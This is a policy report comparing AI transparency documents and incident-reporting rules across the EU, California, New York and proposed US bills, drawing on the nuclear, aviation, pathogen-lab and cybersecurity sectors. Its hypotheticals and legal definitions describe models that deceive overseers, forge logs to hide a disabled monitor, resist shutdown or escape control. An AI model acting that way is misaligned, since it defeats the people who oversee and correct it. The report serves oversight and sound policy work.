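The Act separately requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. AIAL, a research group in Dublin, reported finding 39 of these summaries and thought another 20 should have existed (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026), so a standard format evidently doesn't guarantee that every developer will file a summary.

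Companies can start from METR's (2025) sample framework for the Code, which is in the public domain and includes sections on what goes into a Model Report and when to update it. Officials can go beyond the documents, because the AI Office has been able to demand information and access to models since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission. Mondaq's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that on 24 August the AI Office sent leading developers formal requests for details of their security practices. Model Reports are supposed to describe those practices, so the requests suggest that the reports had left some questions unanswered.

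### The American transparency reports

California's SB 53 requires a much shorter, public document. In it, a frontier developer must give its website and a way to contact the company, along with the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on those uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators, and other steps they took under their safety frameworks.

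This is enough to show that a company made an assessment, but not enough to judge the assessment. The law doesn't require the company to name the version it tested, give the number of questions or describe the testers' methods. A company could arguably comply by writing that it tested Model A for biological risks and found the results acceptable.

The FRONTIER bill has nearly the same list. It doesn't limit the items on risk assessment to large developers, but it ties them to a safety framework that only large developers must have. It also requires "the summaries described in this subsection" to be in a *machine-readable* format, which software can process directly, to make companies' claims easier to verify. But the subsection describes a report and no summaries. The sponsors presumably meant the risk assessments and their results, and the revised text should make that clear.

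Two machine-readable reports may still not be comparable. If one company labels a field "biology score" and another labels one "virology result", a computer can read both but can't determine whether they measure the same thing. The bill would allow, but not require, the under secretary of commerce to prescribe formats. A common list of field names and units would be more useful than the general instruction to use a machine-readable format.

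Another useful rule in the U.S. House of Representatives text bars a developer from knowingly conveying a false impression about any required subject in the public report. This might cover a score that is true but misleading. The rule doesn't extend to the confidential summaries of risks from internal use, where it seems more necessary, since outsiders have at least some chance of catching a misleading public report.

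| Document | Who reads it | Fixed units | Version number | Change log | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Model Documentation Form | Business customers; authorities on request | Yes | Yes | No | Method of estimating compute and energy |
| EU Model Report | AI Office; public summary in some cases | No | On updates | Yes | Explained in words |
| SB 53 transparency report | Public | No | No | No | Not required |
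| FRONTIER transparency report (bill) | Public; under secretary gets any redacted parts | No | No | No | Not required |

None of the four requires the name of a person who vouches for the contents. The FRONTIER bill comes closest, since its separate disclosure statement includes contacts. But the main contact's job is to receive inquiries, so that person might work in public relations and never have seen a test result.

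### Reporting an evaluation so that others can judge it

A test score is the entry most likely to mislead, because many choices affect it and a reader sees only the number. The most detailed standard for reporting those choices is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed with advice from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. It has 28 criteria for reporting *benchmarks* (fixed sets of questions or tasks) on chemical and biological dangers. McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly simple to extend to hacking and other subjects.

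STREAM measures only how well a company describes its tests. A company could get full marks for an excellent description of a useless test, but readers could at least see that the test was useless.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to the public reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, chosen partly because they were among the most detailed available in spring 2025. Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were met only partly, and seven were not met by any. All three reports came out before STREAM, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed, so their results are a poor guide to reports written in late 2026, although the mistakes they found are still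 easy to make.

**What the developer tested.** Small changes to a test can hide a large change in ability. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories. In OpenAI's version, the model picked one correct answer from a list. The test's designers, at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, later ran a harder version in which the model had to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. An official who read only OpenAI's scores would have missed this gain, although OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommended method, which came out after its report.

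A sample question often shows more than a description can, but none of the three reports included one. Anthropic's report covered a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, and outsiders couldn't tell whether they required simple facts or serious planning. A company can black out the name of the pathogen and still show how hard a question is.

The record should also identify who or what marked the answers. Companies increasingly use another AI model as the marker, and researchers have found that some models recognise answers from models in their own family and mark them more leniently. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state whether they compared the automatic marks with those of human experts, and how closely the two agreed.

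**Version tested.** Developers often test an early version of a model because the final one isn't ready. They may also remove the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, to simulate an attacker who has got past it. Both practices are sensible if the record identifies the version tested and includes an estimate of how it differs from the one on sale. Testing versions both with and without safeguards helps developers avoid underestimating what the model can do, because the version without them may be less capable. On two of OpenAI's chemical and biological tests, o1 scored higher with its safeguards than without, possibly because the extra training to stop it refusing had damaged its abilities.

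**Elicitation effort.** *Elicitation* means getting a model to show everything it can do, for example by improving the instructions, providing software tools or allowing more time and more attempts. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical model that scores 47% under standard conditions, 53% with better supporting software, and 64% when it also has more computing time and testers keep the best of five answers. All three scores are accurate, but a company that wanted its model to look safe would publish the lowest.

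The EU's Code requires developers, when testing a model, to at least match the skill of the people who might misuse it. A record should therefore state the tools, the number of attempts, the time limits and the hours staff spent on improvements. None of the three public reports gave full details. Some of these details could help an attacker, and others are commercially valuable. STREAM lets a developer give them to an independent body instead of publishing them, if that body publicly confirms that the work was good enough.

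**The human comparison.** A score of 60% shows very little without a human score to compare it with. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was dangerous. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts and concluded that the model beat them on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. They disclose a flaw in their comparison on the virology test, where the humans took the harder version and the model took the easier one.

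When a model is compared with people, the record should give the number of people, their qualifications, how long they had, what they could look up and how the company motivated them, because a comparison with bored experts working without the internet can make a model look more dangerous than it is. If a comparison with people isn't feasible, a panel of specialists can say in advance what score would worry them. Comparing each model only with the last one is risky, because a series of small increases can add up to a dangerous ability without any single step looking alarming.

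**What would have changed the decision.** Before testing, the company should write down which results would make it add safeguards or delay release, and file them with an outside body. Otherwise it can always find a reason to dismiss a bad result. Anthropic's report gave thresholds for individual tests, and OpenAI had indicative thresholds, but no company clearly stated which combination of results would have changed its conclusion. McCaslin and colleagues give an example of such a rule, in which the risk level rises if a model meets any three of five listed conditions. A company may still change its mind when new evidence arrives, as long as it says so.

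STREAM also covers how much time the safety team had to consider the results before release. This is easy to report and informative, because a team that received its results on Friday probably didn't influence a Monday launch.

### When a form is not enough

A form works when officials can judge each fact separately. If Model A failed even easy questions about growing pathogens, its record would need only the result and enough detail to show that the testers tried hard. The argument for its safety would have only one step, because a model that can't do the easy part is very unlikely to manage the rest.

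The argument gets longer when a model has a dangerous ability and the developer relies on safeguards to contain it. In an invented example, Developer X has a filter that misses 5% of dangerous requests and a monitoring team that misses 10% of what gets past the filter. Together they miss 0.5%. But suppose the developer measured the team's 10% on ordinary test requests, and the team relies on the same software as the filter. The team may then miss everything the filter misses, which would make the combined rate 5%, ten times as high. A form would have a field for each rate but probably not for the assumption that the filter and the team miss requests independently.

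A *safety case* states that assumption explicitly, so a reviewer can challenge it. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The main claim here might be that customers can't get serious help with a biological weapon from Model A. The supporting claims would be that the filter works, that the monitoring works, that the two rarely fail on the same request, and that nobody can steal the weights and run the model without the filter or the monitoring. Each claim needs its own evidence, and the third looks weakest. Developer X could fill in every field on a form correctly without noticing that it had no evidence for that third claim.

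McCaslin and colleagues regard safety cases as an excellent way to connect evidence with conclusions, but far more detailed than a model report needs to be. The section of the EU's Model Report on the reasons for going ahead is close to a safety case. In it, the developer has to justify accepting the remaining risk, state its safety margins and list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. That list is especially useful to officials. If Developer X has written that its justification fails once customers can fine-tune the model, an official who hears about a new fine-tuning service knows to review the report again.

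A safety case can also give false comfort. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and 14 people died, although the aircraft's safety case had recently been completed. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded in 2009 that the people responsible had assumed the Nimrod was safe and treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise. A company with a launch date is similarly tempted to start from the conclusion that its model is safe. It makes sense to require safety cases only for models that have reached a danger threshold, and to have someone outside the company look for flaws in the argument. The reviewer would still need the model record to check the evidence.

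### A record for Model A

The following record is invented. Developer X sends the middle column to the government a week before release and would publish the last column.

| Field | Entry | Public version |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Version 1.0, 28 September 2026 | Same |
| Approved by | R. Okafor, chief risk officer, with direct phone number | Name and title |
| Model version | A-3, for release on 5 October 2026 | Same |
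| Training | 5 January to 4 June 2026; 3.0 × 10^26 operations, from chip logs, ±5% | Compute only |
| Internal use | Research and coding since 5 June 2026 | Same |
| AI work on next model | 5 June to 4 September: 40,000 changes; people examined 2,000 (5%), chosen at random | "About 5% examined" |
| Protection of weights | Built to stop criminal groups, but not insiders or state agencies; two known gaps, repair due 30 October | "Weights are closed" |
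| Hacking test | 50 tasks: find and exploit a flaw in industrial software; an outside firm wrote them; software marks pass or fail | Same |
| Version tested | A-2, trained not to refuse; A-3 has extra safety training and scores the same on general coding | Same |
| Testing effort | One attempt per task, 30 minutes, no debugging tools; two engineers spent three days on instructions | Same |
| **Result** | **34 of 50 (68%); 95% interval 54% to 79%** | Same |
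| Human comparison | Six professional testers, one attempt per task, four hours, debugging tools: 35 of 50 (70%); interval 56% to 81% | Same |
| Result that would change the decision | 35 or more: postpone release and tell CAISI; lodged with CAISI on 3 August | Same |
| Known weakness | Outside testers needed 40 hours to get detailed answers to most restricted biology questions; not fixed; biology tools limited to vetted users | Left out |
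| Sent separately | Unrepaired flaw in water-treatment software, 14 September | Left out |
| Not tested | Hacking tasks longer than one day | Same |
| Change log | First version | Same |

If Developer X had shortened the hacking entry to "68%, below our threshold of 70%", an official would reasonably conclude that the model had stayed under the limit and move on to the next file.

The interval makes that conclusion much less certain. It treats the 50 tasks as a sample of all the similar tasks the outside firm could have written. The standard error, which measures how much the score would vary between such samples, is the square root of 0.68 × 0.32 ÷ 50, or about 6.6 percentage points. Roughly two standard errors either side of 68% gives 55% to 81%. The interval in the record is 54% to 79%, calculated with the Wilson method, a refinement that works better for small samples. The 70% threshold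 is well inside that range. A model that could solve 75% of such tasks would solve 34 or fewer of the 50 about one time in six. Model A was also only one task short of the threshold, so an official who saw the interval would treat the result as undecided.

Adding tasks would narrow the interval, but only slowly. Developer X would need about 335 tasks to narrow it to 5 points either side, and about 2,100 to narrow it to 2 points. An easier solution would be to change the rule so that a model counts as below the threshold only if its whole interval is below it. On a test of 50 tasks, Model A would then have to solve 28 or fewer to count as below it. A company that found this too strict could run a longer test.

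The interval accounts for the choice of tasks but not for weak testing. Model A had half an hour and no debugging tools, while the human professionals had four hours and could use them. Real attackers would not limit themselves in this way. An official who read the line on testing effort would treat 68% as nearer the low end of what Model A can do, and would ask for another run before release.

Suppose that Developer X retests the same model four days after it seemed to pass. This time the model gets the same tools and time as the professionals, and five attempts at each task. It solves 43 of the 50 tasks, or 86%, with an interval of 74% to 93%. Even the bottom of that range is above the threshold.

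Some of the increase comes from the extra attempts, which the professionals didn't have. Whether extra attempts should count depends on the attack. Someone testing a stolen copy of a program at home can fail repeatedly without anyone noticing, but someone attacking a working water plant may set off an alarm on the first try. Developer X should report the score on the first attempt as well, and keep the original result in the record. The change log entry might read: "Version 1.1, 2 October 2026. Added second hacking test with more time, tools and attempts: 43 of 50. Threshold reached. Release postponed; CAISI told the same day."

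## Reportable events in nuclear power, aviation, pathogen research and cybersecurity

A model record describes Model A as it was on the day Developer X filed it. If the model does something alarming soon afterwards, officials need to hear about it well before the next version of the record. Reactor operators, airlines and laboratories have followed rules for urgent reports for years, so people drafting AI laws often start from those rules.

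In *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats*, Ortega (2025) calls an industry "security-critical" if its worst case could kill at least thousands of people within months, and argues that civilian nuclear power, aviation, dual-use life science and frontier AI all qualify. Ortega applies the term to whole industries, while this report applies it to information.

### Do these industries belong together?

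Ortega cites a 1975 government study that estimated the worst reactor accident would cause about 3,000 early deaths and up to 60,000 later deaths from cancer. Chernobyl killed 2 workers within hours and 22 more people over the next month, and one estimate of the eventual cancer deaths is 4,000. In aviation, the 1977 collision at Tenerife killed 583 people and the attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000. An anthrax leak in the Soviet Union killed 68 people in 1979, and one paper estimated that an escaped pandemic pathogen could kill tens of millions.

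None of these accidents killed thousands of people within months. Aviation qualifies only because of a deliberate attack, and the other two sectors qualify because of forecasts. Like theirs, the case for including AI rests on a forecast of harm that has not yet happened. Ortega accepted in March 2025 that publicly available AI systems did not yet seem to pose such threats, but argued for including them because their dangerous capabilities were growing fast.

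But industries with similar worst cases may need different reporting rules. A reactor stays in one place, the regulator has licensed it, and engineers have spent decades cataloguing how it fails. The nuclear rules can therefore name emergency diesel generators and specify what must happen when they start. Nobody could write a list this precise for Model A, which may run in several data centres at once and have a successor within months. Cybersecurity, which isn't one of Ortega's sectors, is closer to AI in this respect, because an intruder can strike from anywhere and will change methods once defenders detect them. However, its main US reporting law is the least tested of the four fields' reporting rules.

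### Nuclear power

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, a plant must phone the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) within a time that depends on the event:

- one hour, if the plant declares an emergency or departs from its operating limits to deal with one;
- four hours, if it starts a shutdown that its operating limits require, or if an automatic system unexpectedly shuts down a running reactor;
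- eight hours, if its safety barriers are seriously degraded, or if something "could have prevented" a system from doing a vital job such as removing heat from the reactor.

Many of these triggers require no harm. Ortega describes a 2024 notice from a Connecticut plant after a structure that helps contain radiation in a meltdown had been out of action for eight hours, though there was no sign that a meltdown was coming.

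Under the eight-hour rule's "could have prevented" test, plants don't have to report the failure of a single component if a backup in the same system was working, because reporting every broken pump would produce far too many calls. The rule for written reports, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensee event report system*, also requires a report when one cause disables two supposedly independent parts of a safety system. Developer X's filter and monitoring team had this kind of weakness, since both relied on the same software.

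A plant must also call the NRC within four hours if it plans a press release about a safety matter or tells another government agency about one. This trigger is easy to copy. Nobody has to decide how serious the event is, because the company has already shown that it considers the event important.

After the first call, the plant's operator must immediately report any worsening of conditions, whether countermeasures are working, and "information related to plant behavior that is not understood". This last duty would suit AI especially well, because engineers often notice strange model behavior long before they can explain it. A rule that covered only explained events would let them wait to report it.

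The written report is due within 60 days of discovery. It covers the sequence of events, the causes if known, how the staff discovered each failure, what backups were available, similar past events at the plant and the planned repairs. Someone who understands nuclear plants but doesn't know this one must be able to follow it. An AI rule with the same standard would stop developers from filing reports full of internal project names.

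The rules surrounding immediate notification may soon change, because the NRC proposed a broad rewrite of its licensing rules in July 2026, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. An earlier redesign, the newer framework for commercial plants, kept the requirement and has its own version in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating commercial nuclear plants*.

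### Aviation

Aircraft operators report to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* defines an incident broadly, as an occurrence other than an accident that affects or could affect the safety of operations. But operators must immediately notify the NTSB only of accidents, overdue aircraft that may have crashed, and twelve listed kinds of serious incident. These include in-flight fires, flight control failures, a crew member too ill to work, and the loss of more than half of the cockpit displays.

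The list includes some near misses and describes them in terms a pilot can apply. Many aircraft carry a system that warns of approaching traffic and issues instructions to climb or descend. The operator of an aircraft on an instrument flight plan must report such an instruction if following it was necessary to avert a substantial risk of collision. Airlines must also report landing on the wrong runway, even if the runway was empty.

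The first notice covers basic facts such as the aircraft, the position, the number of people hurt and the damage "so far as is known". The operator must file a written report within 10 days of an accident, but after a listed incident only if the NTSB requests one. The NTSB can therefore learn of a near-collision by phone and then decide whether to request a written report. Operators must also preserve wreckage, recordings and internal memos. A separate system collects confidential, voluntary reports of smaller mistakes.

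### Listed pathogens

The US government keeps a list of "select agents", dangerous pathogens and toxins such as Ebola virus and ricin. Its rules on these agents apply to anyone who holds them, whatever the experiment, unlike the policies on dual-use research. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a laboratory must immediately report a theft, loss or release to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Agriculture Department's animal and plant health service (APHIS), and must send a completed form within seven days.

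A laboratory must report a theft or loss even if it recovers the material, so a manager has no excuse to delay the report while searching for a missing vial. It would make sense to treat an unexplained copy of Model A's weights the same way, especially since finding the copy would not show whether anyone had made another.

A laboratory release is reportable if it exposes a worker or gets past the main containment barriers, even if no one falls ill. This threshold is fairly clear for bacteria, but it is much harder to define when a model has "escaped", because developers routinely give models access to the internet and to other companies' software.

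The rules also cover reporting within the laboratory, because it can't notify the authorities of a problem until its own staff report it. People with access to select agents must immediately tell a designated official about lost keys or passwords, suspicious visitors and signs that someone has altered the inventory. Laboratories must also give staff the contact details of government hotlines that take anonymous reports.

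### Cybersecurity

The cyber rules apply to far more organisations. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) requires a company to report a serious cyber incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. The 72 hours start when the company "reasonably believes" the incident has happened, and CISA may not set a shorter deadline. The company must send updates whenever it learns something substantially new, until it tells CISA that it has fully resolved the incident.

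CIRCIA has a higher reporting threshold than the nuclear and aviation rules. A company must report an incident only if it causes harm such as a substantial loss of data, a serious effect on safety or a disruption of business. A company that stops an attack before it causes such harm need not report it but may do so voluntarily. Under the U.S. Code, CISA can ask a company for more information if it believes the company has hidden an incident.

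Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) after attacks such as those on SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline raised concerns about relying on voluntary reports, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*. The duty to report hasn't started because it depends on a final rule. CISA missed the statutory deadline of October 2025 and then a target of May 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026). It also missed a September target, and sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. The rule was still under review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) predicts that it will take effect in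 early 2027.

Until then, narrower duties apply, such as the 72-hour rule for defence contractors that Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* mentions.

### The four sets of rules compared

| | Nuclear power | Aviation | Listed pathogens | Cybersecurity (CIRCIA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Emergencies, listed system events, loss of a safety function | Accidents and twelve kinds of serious incident | Theft, loss or release | Substantial cyber incident; ransom payment |
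| Is harm necessary? | No | No | No | Yes, except for ransom payments |
| Do near misses count? | Yes, if a safety function could have failed | Yes, if listed | Yes, such as exposure without illness or a vial that turns up | No; voluntary |
| First deadline | 1, 4 or 8 hours | Immediately | Immediately | 72 hours; 24 hours after a ransom payment |
| Follow-up | Updates during the event; written report within 60 days for most serious events | Written report within 10 days of an accident; after an incident, on request | Form within 7 days | Updates until the company resolves the incident |
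| Recipient | NRC | NTSB | CDC or APHIS; also law enforcement for theft or loss | CISA |
| Status | In force | In force | In force | Awaiting final rule |

CIRCIA's higher threshold for reporting looks more reasonable given how many organisations it would cover. CISA estimated that its proposal would apply to about 316,000, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). If each had one reportable incident every ten years, CISA would receive about 87 reports a day. If they had to report every blocked attack, it would receive more than it could read. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a government could ask them to report near misses and still read every report.

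### What the reports have achieved

The nuclear system produces a manageable number of notices. According to PolicyRisk's *NRC Renews Nuclear Event Reporting Forms, Business as Usual* (2026), the NRC expects about 563 telephone notices a year from all its licensees, or roughly eleven a week. The agency estimates that these take companies 281.5 hours in total, or half an hour each, though a full investigation takes far longer.

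The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) removed some reporting triggers to cut back reports on events "of little or no safety significance". The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has instead expanded its list of reportable events. *NTSB Amends Reporting Requirements for Aircraft Accidents and Incidents* (Antonecchia, 2010) describes a single rule that added or changed six items.

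Laboratories at 230 registered organisations sent the Federal Select Agent Program 282 reports in 2024. The program counted nine losses, 273 releases and no thefts, and none of the releases made anyone ill. In the system's first years, from February 2003 to the end of 2006, the health and agriculture departments (HHS and USDA) received only 83 reports, about 21 a year.

Early counts were low partly because laboratories under-reported, so the thirteenfold increase does not mean that laboratories became thirteen times as dangerous. In 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis from a listed bacterium, and the university did not tell the CDC until 2007, after a watchdog group had asked for its records. The CDC suspended the university's work with select agents, and in 2008 the university agreed to pay $1 million. These penalties gave other laboratories good reason to report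 more carefully. A rising count may therefore reflect better reporting, and an AI regulator that treats every increase as a failure will discourage companies from reporting.

Small events can also show where to look for a remedy. *Records Reveal Safety Lapses, Violations at US Labs*, by the conservative campaign group Judicial Watch, uses an official report to list causes for 193 releases. In 138 of them, people had handled an agent outside a safety cabinet or similar protective equipment, a pattern that no single case would have shown.

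Voluntary reporting works poorly in cybersecurity. In 2022, the FBI secretly spent months inside the network of Hive, a ransomware gang, and found that only about a fifth of the gang's victims had reported to law enforcement. Ransomware victims have particular reasons to keep quiet, so the figure may not carry over to AI developers, but developers would also have to worry about lawsuits and their reputation.

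Reported events have changed the rules for a whole industry. In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to cable insulation. The fire disabled several safety systems because cables for the main equipment and its backups ran close together. Nobody died and the reactor core was not damaged. Ortega notes that the NRC started a fire safety research programme, which led to new rules in 1980. These required plants across the country to separate or shield such cables. The remedy was sound, but it took five years, and a frontier AI developer might release a dozen models in that time.

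Reporting failed before the better-known accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators who misread their instruments cut back the emergency cooling. The plant was running at low power and was not seriously damaged. The NRC knew about the event, and an engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged the company to warn other operators. No clear warning reached Three Mile Island, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. In March 1979 its operators made the same mistake after a valve stuck open, and part of the core melted.

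The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then changed how it received information. Its *Immediate Reporting of Significant Events at Operating Nuclear Power Reactors* describes a dedicated telephone line from each plant to a duty officer available around the clock. According to Ortega, the NRC also stationed at least two of its staff at every plant. Before the accident, the NRC and the manufacturer had not passed on what they already knew, so a phone line alone would not have prevented it.

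### Patterns that carry over to AI

All four sectors separate the first notice from the full explanation. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a deadline produces unreliable reports if it assumes that the company has already found the root cause. This is a fair objection to a single report with a short deadline, but a weak one when the rules require a phone call within hours and a written analysis within weeks, because a nuclear plant can report a failed pump by phone before it knows why the pump failed.

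Aviation and nuclear power both require some near misses to be reported. This fits poorly with the Forum's view that near misses mostly belong in voluntary channels, since the Forum cites both industries as sources of lessons. Both limit the number of reports by tying the duty to something observable, such as an alarm or the loss of a backup. For an AI developer, that could be a monitor stopping an agent from copying the model's weights to an outside server. "The model behaved worryingly" would be a much worse trigger, because two engineers could read the same log and disagree about whether it had.

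The nuclear wording about safety functions is harder to apply to AI. It works because everyone agrees on what a reactor's safety systems are for, but AI developers have no shared list of safety functions. Ortega proposes using each developer's own written case for its model's safety instead.

A drafter also has to choose when the reporting period starts, which can matter more than its length. Suppose Developer X finds a copy of Model A's weights on an unfamiliar server at noon on Monday, and its security team concludes at noon on Thursday that someone has probably stolen them. Under a rule like the one for pathogens, the company would have to call on Monday, because it can't account for the copy. Under one like CIRCIA's, it could argue that the 72 hours began on Thursday and report as late as noon on Sunday, at least six days after the theft.

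The early call will sometimes be a false alarm. If an engineer made the copy for a legitimate test, the company has lost half an hour and can withdraw the report. The rule should explicitly exempt withdrawn reports from penalties, or the security team will go back to waiting until it is sure.

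## Defining and reporting an AI incident

California law and the FRONTIER bill define a *critical safety incident* in nearly the same words, but California's definition covers a theft of weights only if it leads to death or injury. If a thief copied the weights of Model A and nobody was hurt, the hypothetical Developer X would have to report the theft within 72 hours under the FRONTIER bill, but would not have to report it under California law.

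### Whether somebody has to be hurt

California's SB 53, in the copy that AGORA archives, counts four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them without authority, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
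- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A thief might keep stolen weights for months before using them. If the developer has to report the theft only once someone is injured, the report will come too late to help anyone find the copy. The developer would also have to know that the injury came from its own model. The rule on catastrophic risk would require a report even later, because on the natural reading it applies only after a catastrophe, which officials would already know about from the news.

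The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) reports that the changes made to the bill to address opponents' concerns included limiting certain categories of incident to those that actually result in harm.

This change also weakened the law's emergency rule, which gives a developer 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority about a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A theft only becomes a critical safety incident once it has injured someone. Suppose Developer X learned that a gang was using a stolen copy of Model A to plan an attack on a water plant the next day. Read literally, the 24-hour rule would not apply until the attack had hurt somebody. A sensible company would call the police anyway, but the law shouldn't leave that decision to the company.

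The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, repeats California's four definitions and so has the same gaps. In both states, every frontier developer must report incidents, whatever its revenue.

The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER bill drops the injury condition for both weights and loss of control. Unauthorised access to weights would count as an incident even if the intruder copied nothing. This is a clear improvement, because access logs usually show whether someone got in. Loss of control is harder to establish because the bill doesn't define it. For example, it's unclear whether an agent that keeps working for ten seconds after an engineer tells it to stop would qualify. California's injury condition at least excludes such trivial cases, so a bill that removes the condition needs to define loss of control.

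The AI Incident Reporting bill, the second U.S. House of Representatives text, is much broader. A developer would report thefts of weights and attempted thefts that it thinks had a credible chance of success. It would also report a model that tries to deceive its operators, resist shutdown or obtain unauthorised access to systems. Some capabilities would be reportable too, such as a model's ability to speed up AI research without being prompted, if the developer believes this could have serious consequences for security.

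The bill sets no minimum level of seriousness for a model's behaviour. An agent that tries to open a folder it has no permission to read arguably meets the definition, and a large developer's agents might do this thousands of times a day. The near-miss rule is drafted more carefully and covers serious harm that only luck or an outsider prevented, but not harm that the developer's own safeguards stopped. None of these duties would start until the Commerce Department issued regulations specifying which models they cover.

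The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. Latham & Watkins list the outcomes that make an incident serious: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Theft of model weights isn't on that list. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cases where a thief, or the model itself, removes weights from secure storage. The deadline applies even if nobody is hurt. A company that hasn't signed the Code could argue that the Act alone doesn't require it to report such a theft. Latham & Watkins count the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves unanswered.

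### Tests designed to provoke deception

Developers deliberately try to get their models to cheat and deceive, to find out whether they will. If companies had to file an urgent report every time a test elicited this behavior, they would have a reason to run fewer tests. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER bill therefore all exempt deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

The exemption applies only to tests designed to provoke deception. Suppose Model A forges a log during an ordinary coding test to hide that it has switched off a monitor. The exemption wouldn't apply, so Developer X would have to decide whether the forgery showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk". Two companies could easily reach different answers.

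Suppose Developer X tests whether Model A would switch off a monitor, and the model does so in 30 out of 100 trials. Under these three texts, this isn't a critical safety incident, even though it may be the company's most worrying finding of the year.

The AI Incident Reporting bill has a much narrower exemption. It applies only if the test is the only reason for the behaviour, the model is not in production use, and the behaviour is not "indicative of analogous behavior in deployment". This last condition nearly cancels the exemption, because tests are meant to show how a model will behave in use. To rely on the exemption, Developer X would have to argue that its own test was unrealistic.

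A better rule would exempt the result from urgent reporting but require the company to include it, along with the number of trials, in the next update to the model record. Officials would then learn about the 30 trials, and companies wouldn't have to file an emergency notice every time a test worked.

### When the reporting period starts

A reporting deadline can shift by weeks depending on which event starts the clock. Suppose a monitor flags on 1 October that Model A may be deceiving its overseers during ordinary internal use. By 3 October, engineers have logs that would convince most experts. On 20 October, they finish investigating and conclude that it was a critical safety incident.

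SB 53 gives the company 15 days to report after "discovering the critical safety incident". Developer X could argue that it discovered the incident on 20 October and report as late as 4 November.

The RAISE Act gives the developer 72 hours to report, starting either from a determination that an incident has occurred or from when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) summarises this as a "reasonable belief" standard, and on that reading the report is due on 6 October. But the word "or" might let a company argue that it may choose the later date, 23 October. The FRONTIER bill avoids this problem by mentioning only reasonable belief.

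The bill also prevents a company from gaining time by refusing to draw a conclusion, because the 72 hours start when the developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief". Under the AI Incident Reporting bill, by contrast, the developer has seven days from when it "knows, or reasonably believes" that something reportable has happened. A company that had carefully avoided forming a view could claim that it didn't yet hold that belief.

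The EU Code sets different deadlines for different harms. They run from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights law.

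The Code treats a stolen file as more urgent than a death. This order makes sense if the purpose of reporting is to let officials limit the damage, because a power failure or a theft may still be getting worse when the report arrives. But a death can also be the first sign of an attack that is still under way, and the Code has no separate deadline for imminent danger.

After the first report, the developer sends an update at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Root cause analysis can wait until after the first report, but that report must describe the chain of events as far as the developer knows it. The developer must also record what it doesn't know yet.

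SB 53 and the RAISE Act allow a developer to amend its report but don't require it to.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code | FRONTIER bill | AI Incident Reporting bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights, nobody hurt | No | No | Yes, if the breach is serious | Yes | Yes, and credible attempts |
| Loss of control, nobody hurt | No | No | Only if it leads to a listed harm or breach | Yes | Yes, and attempts by the model |
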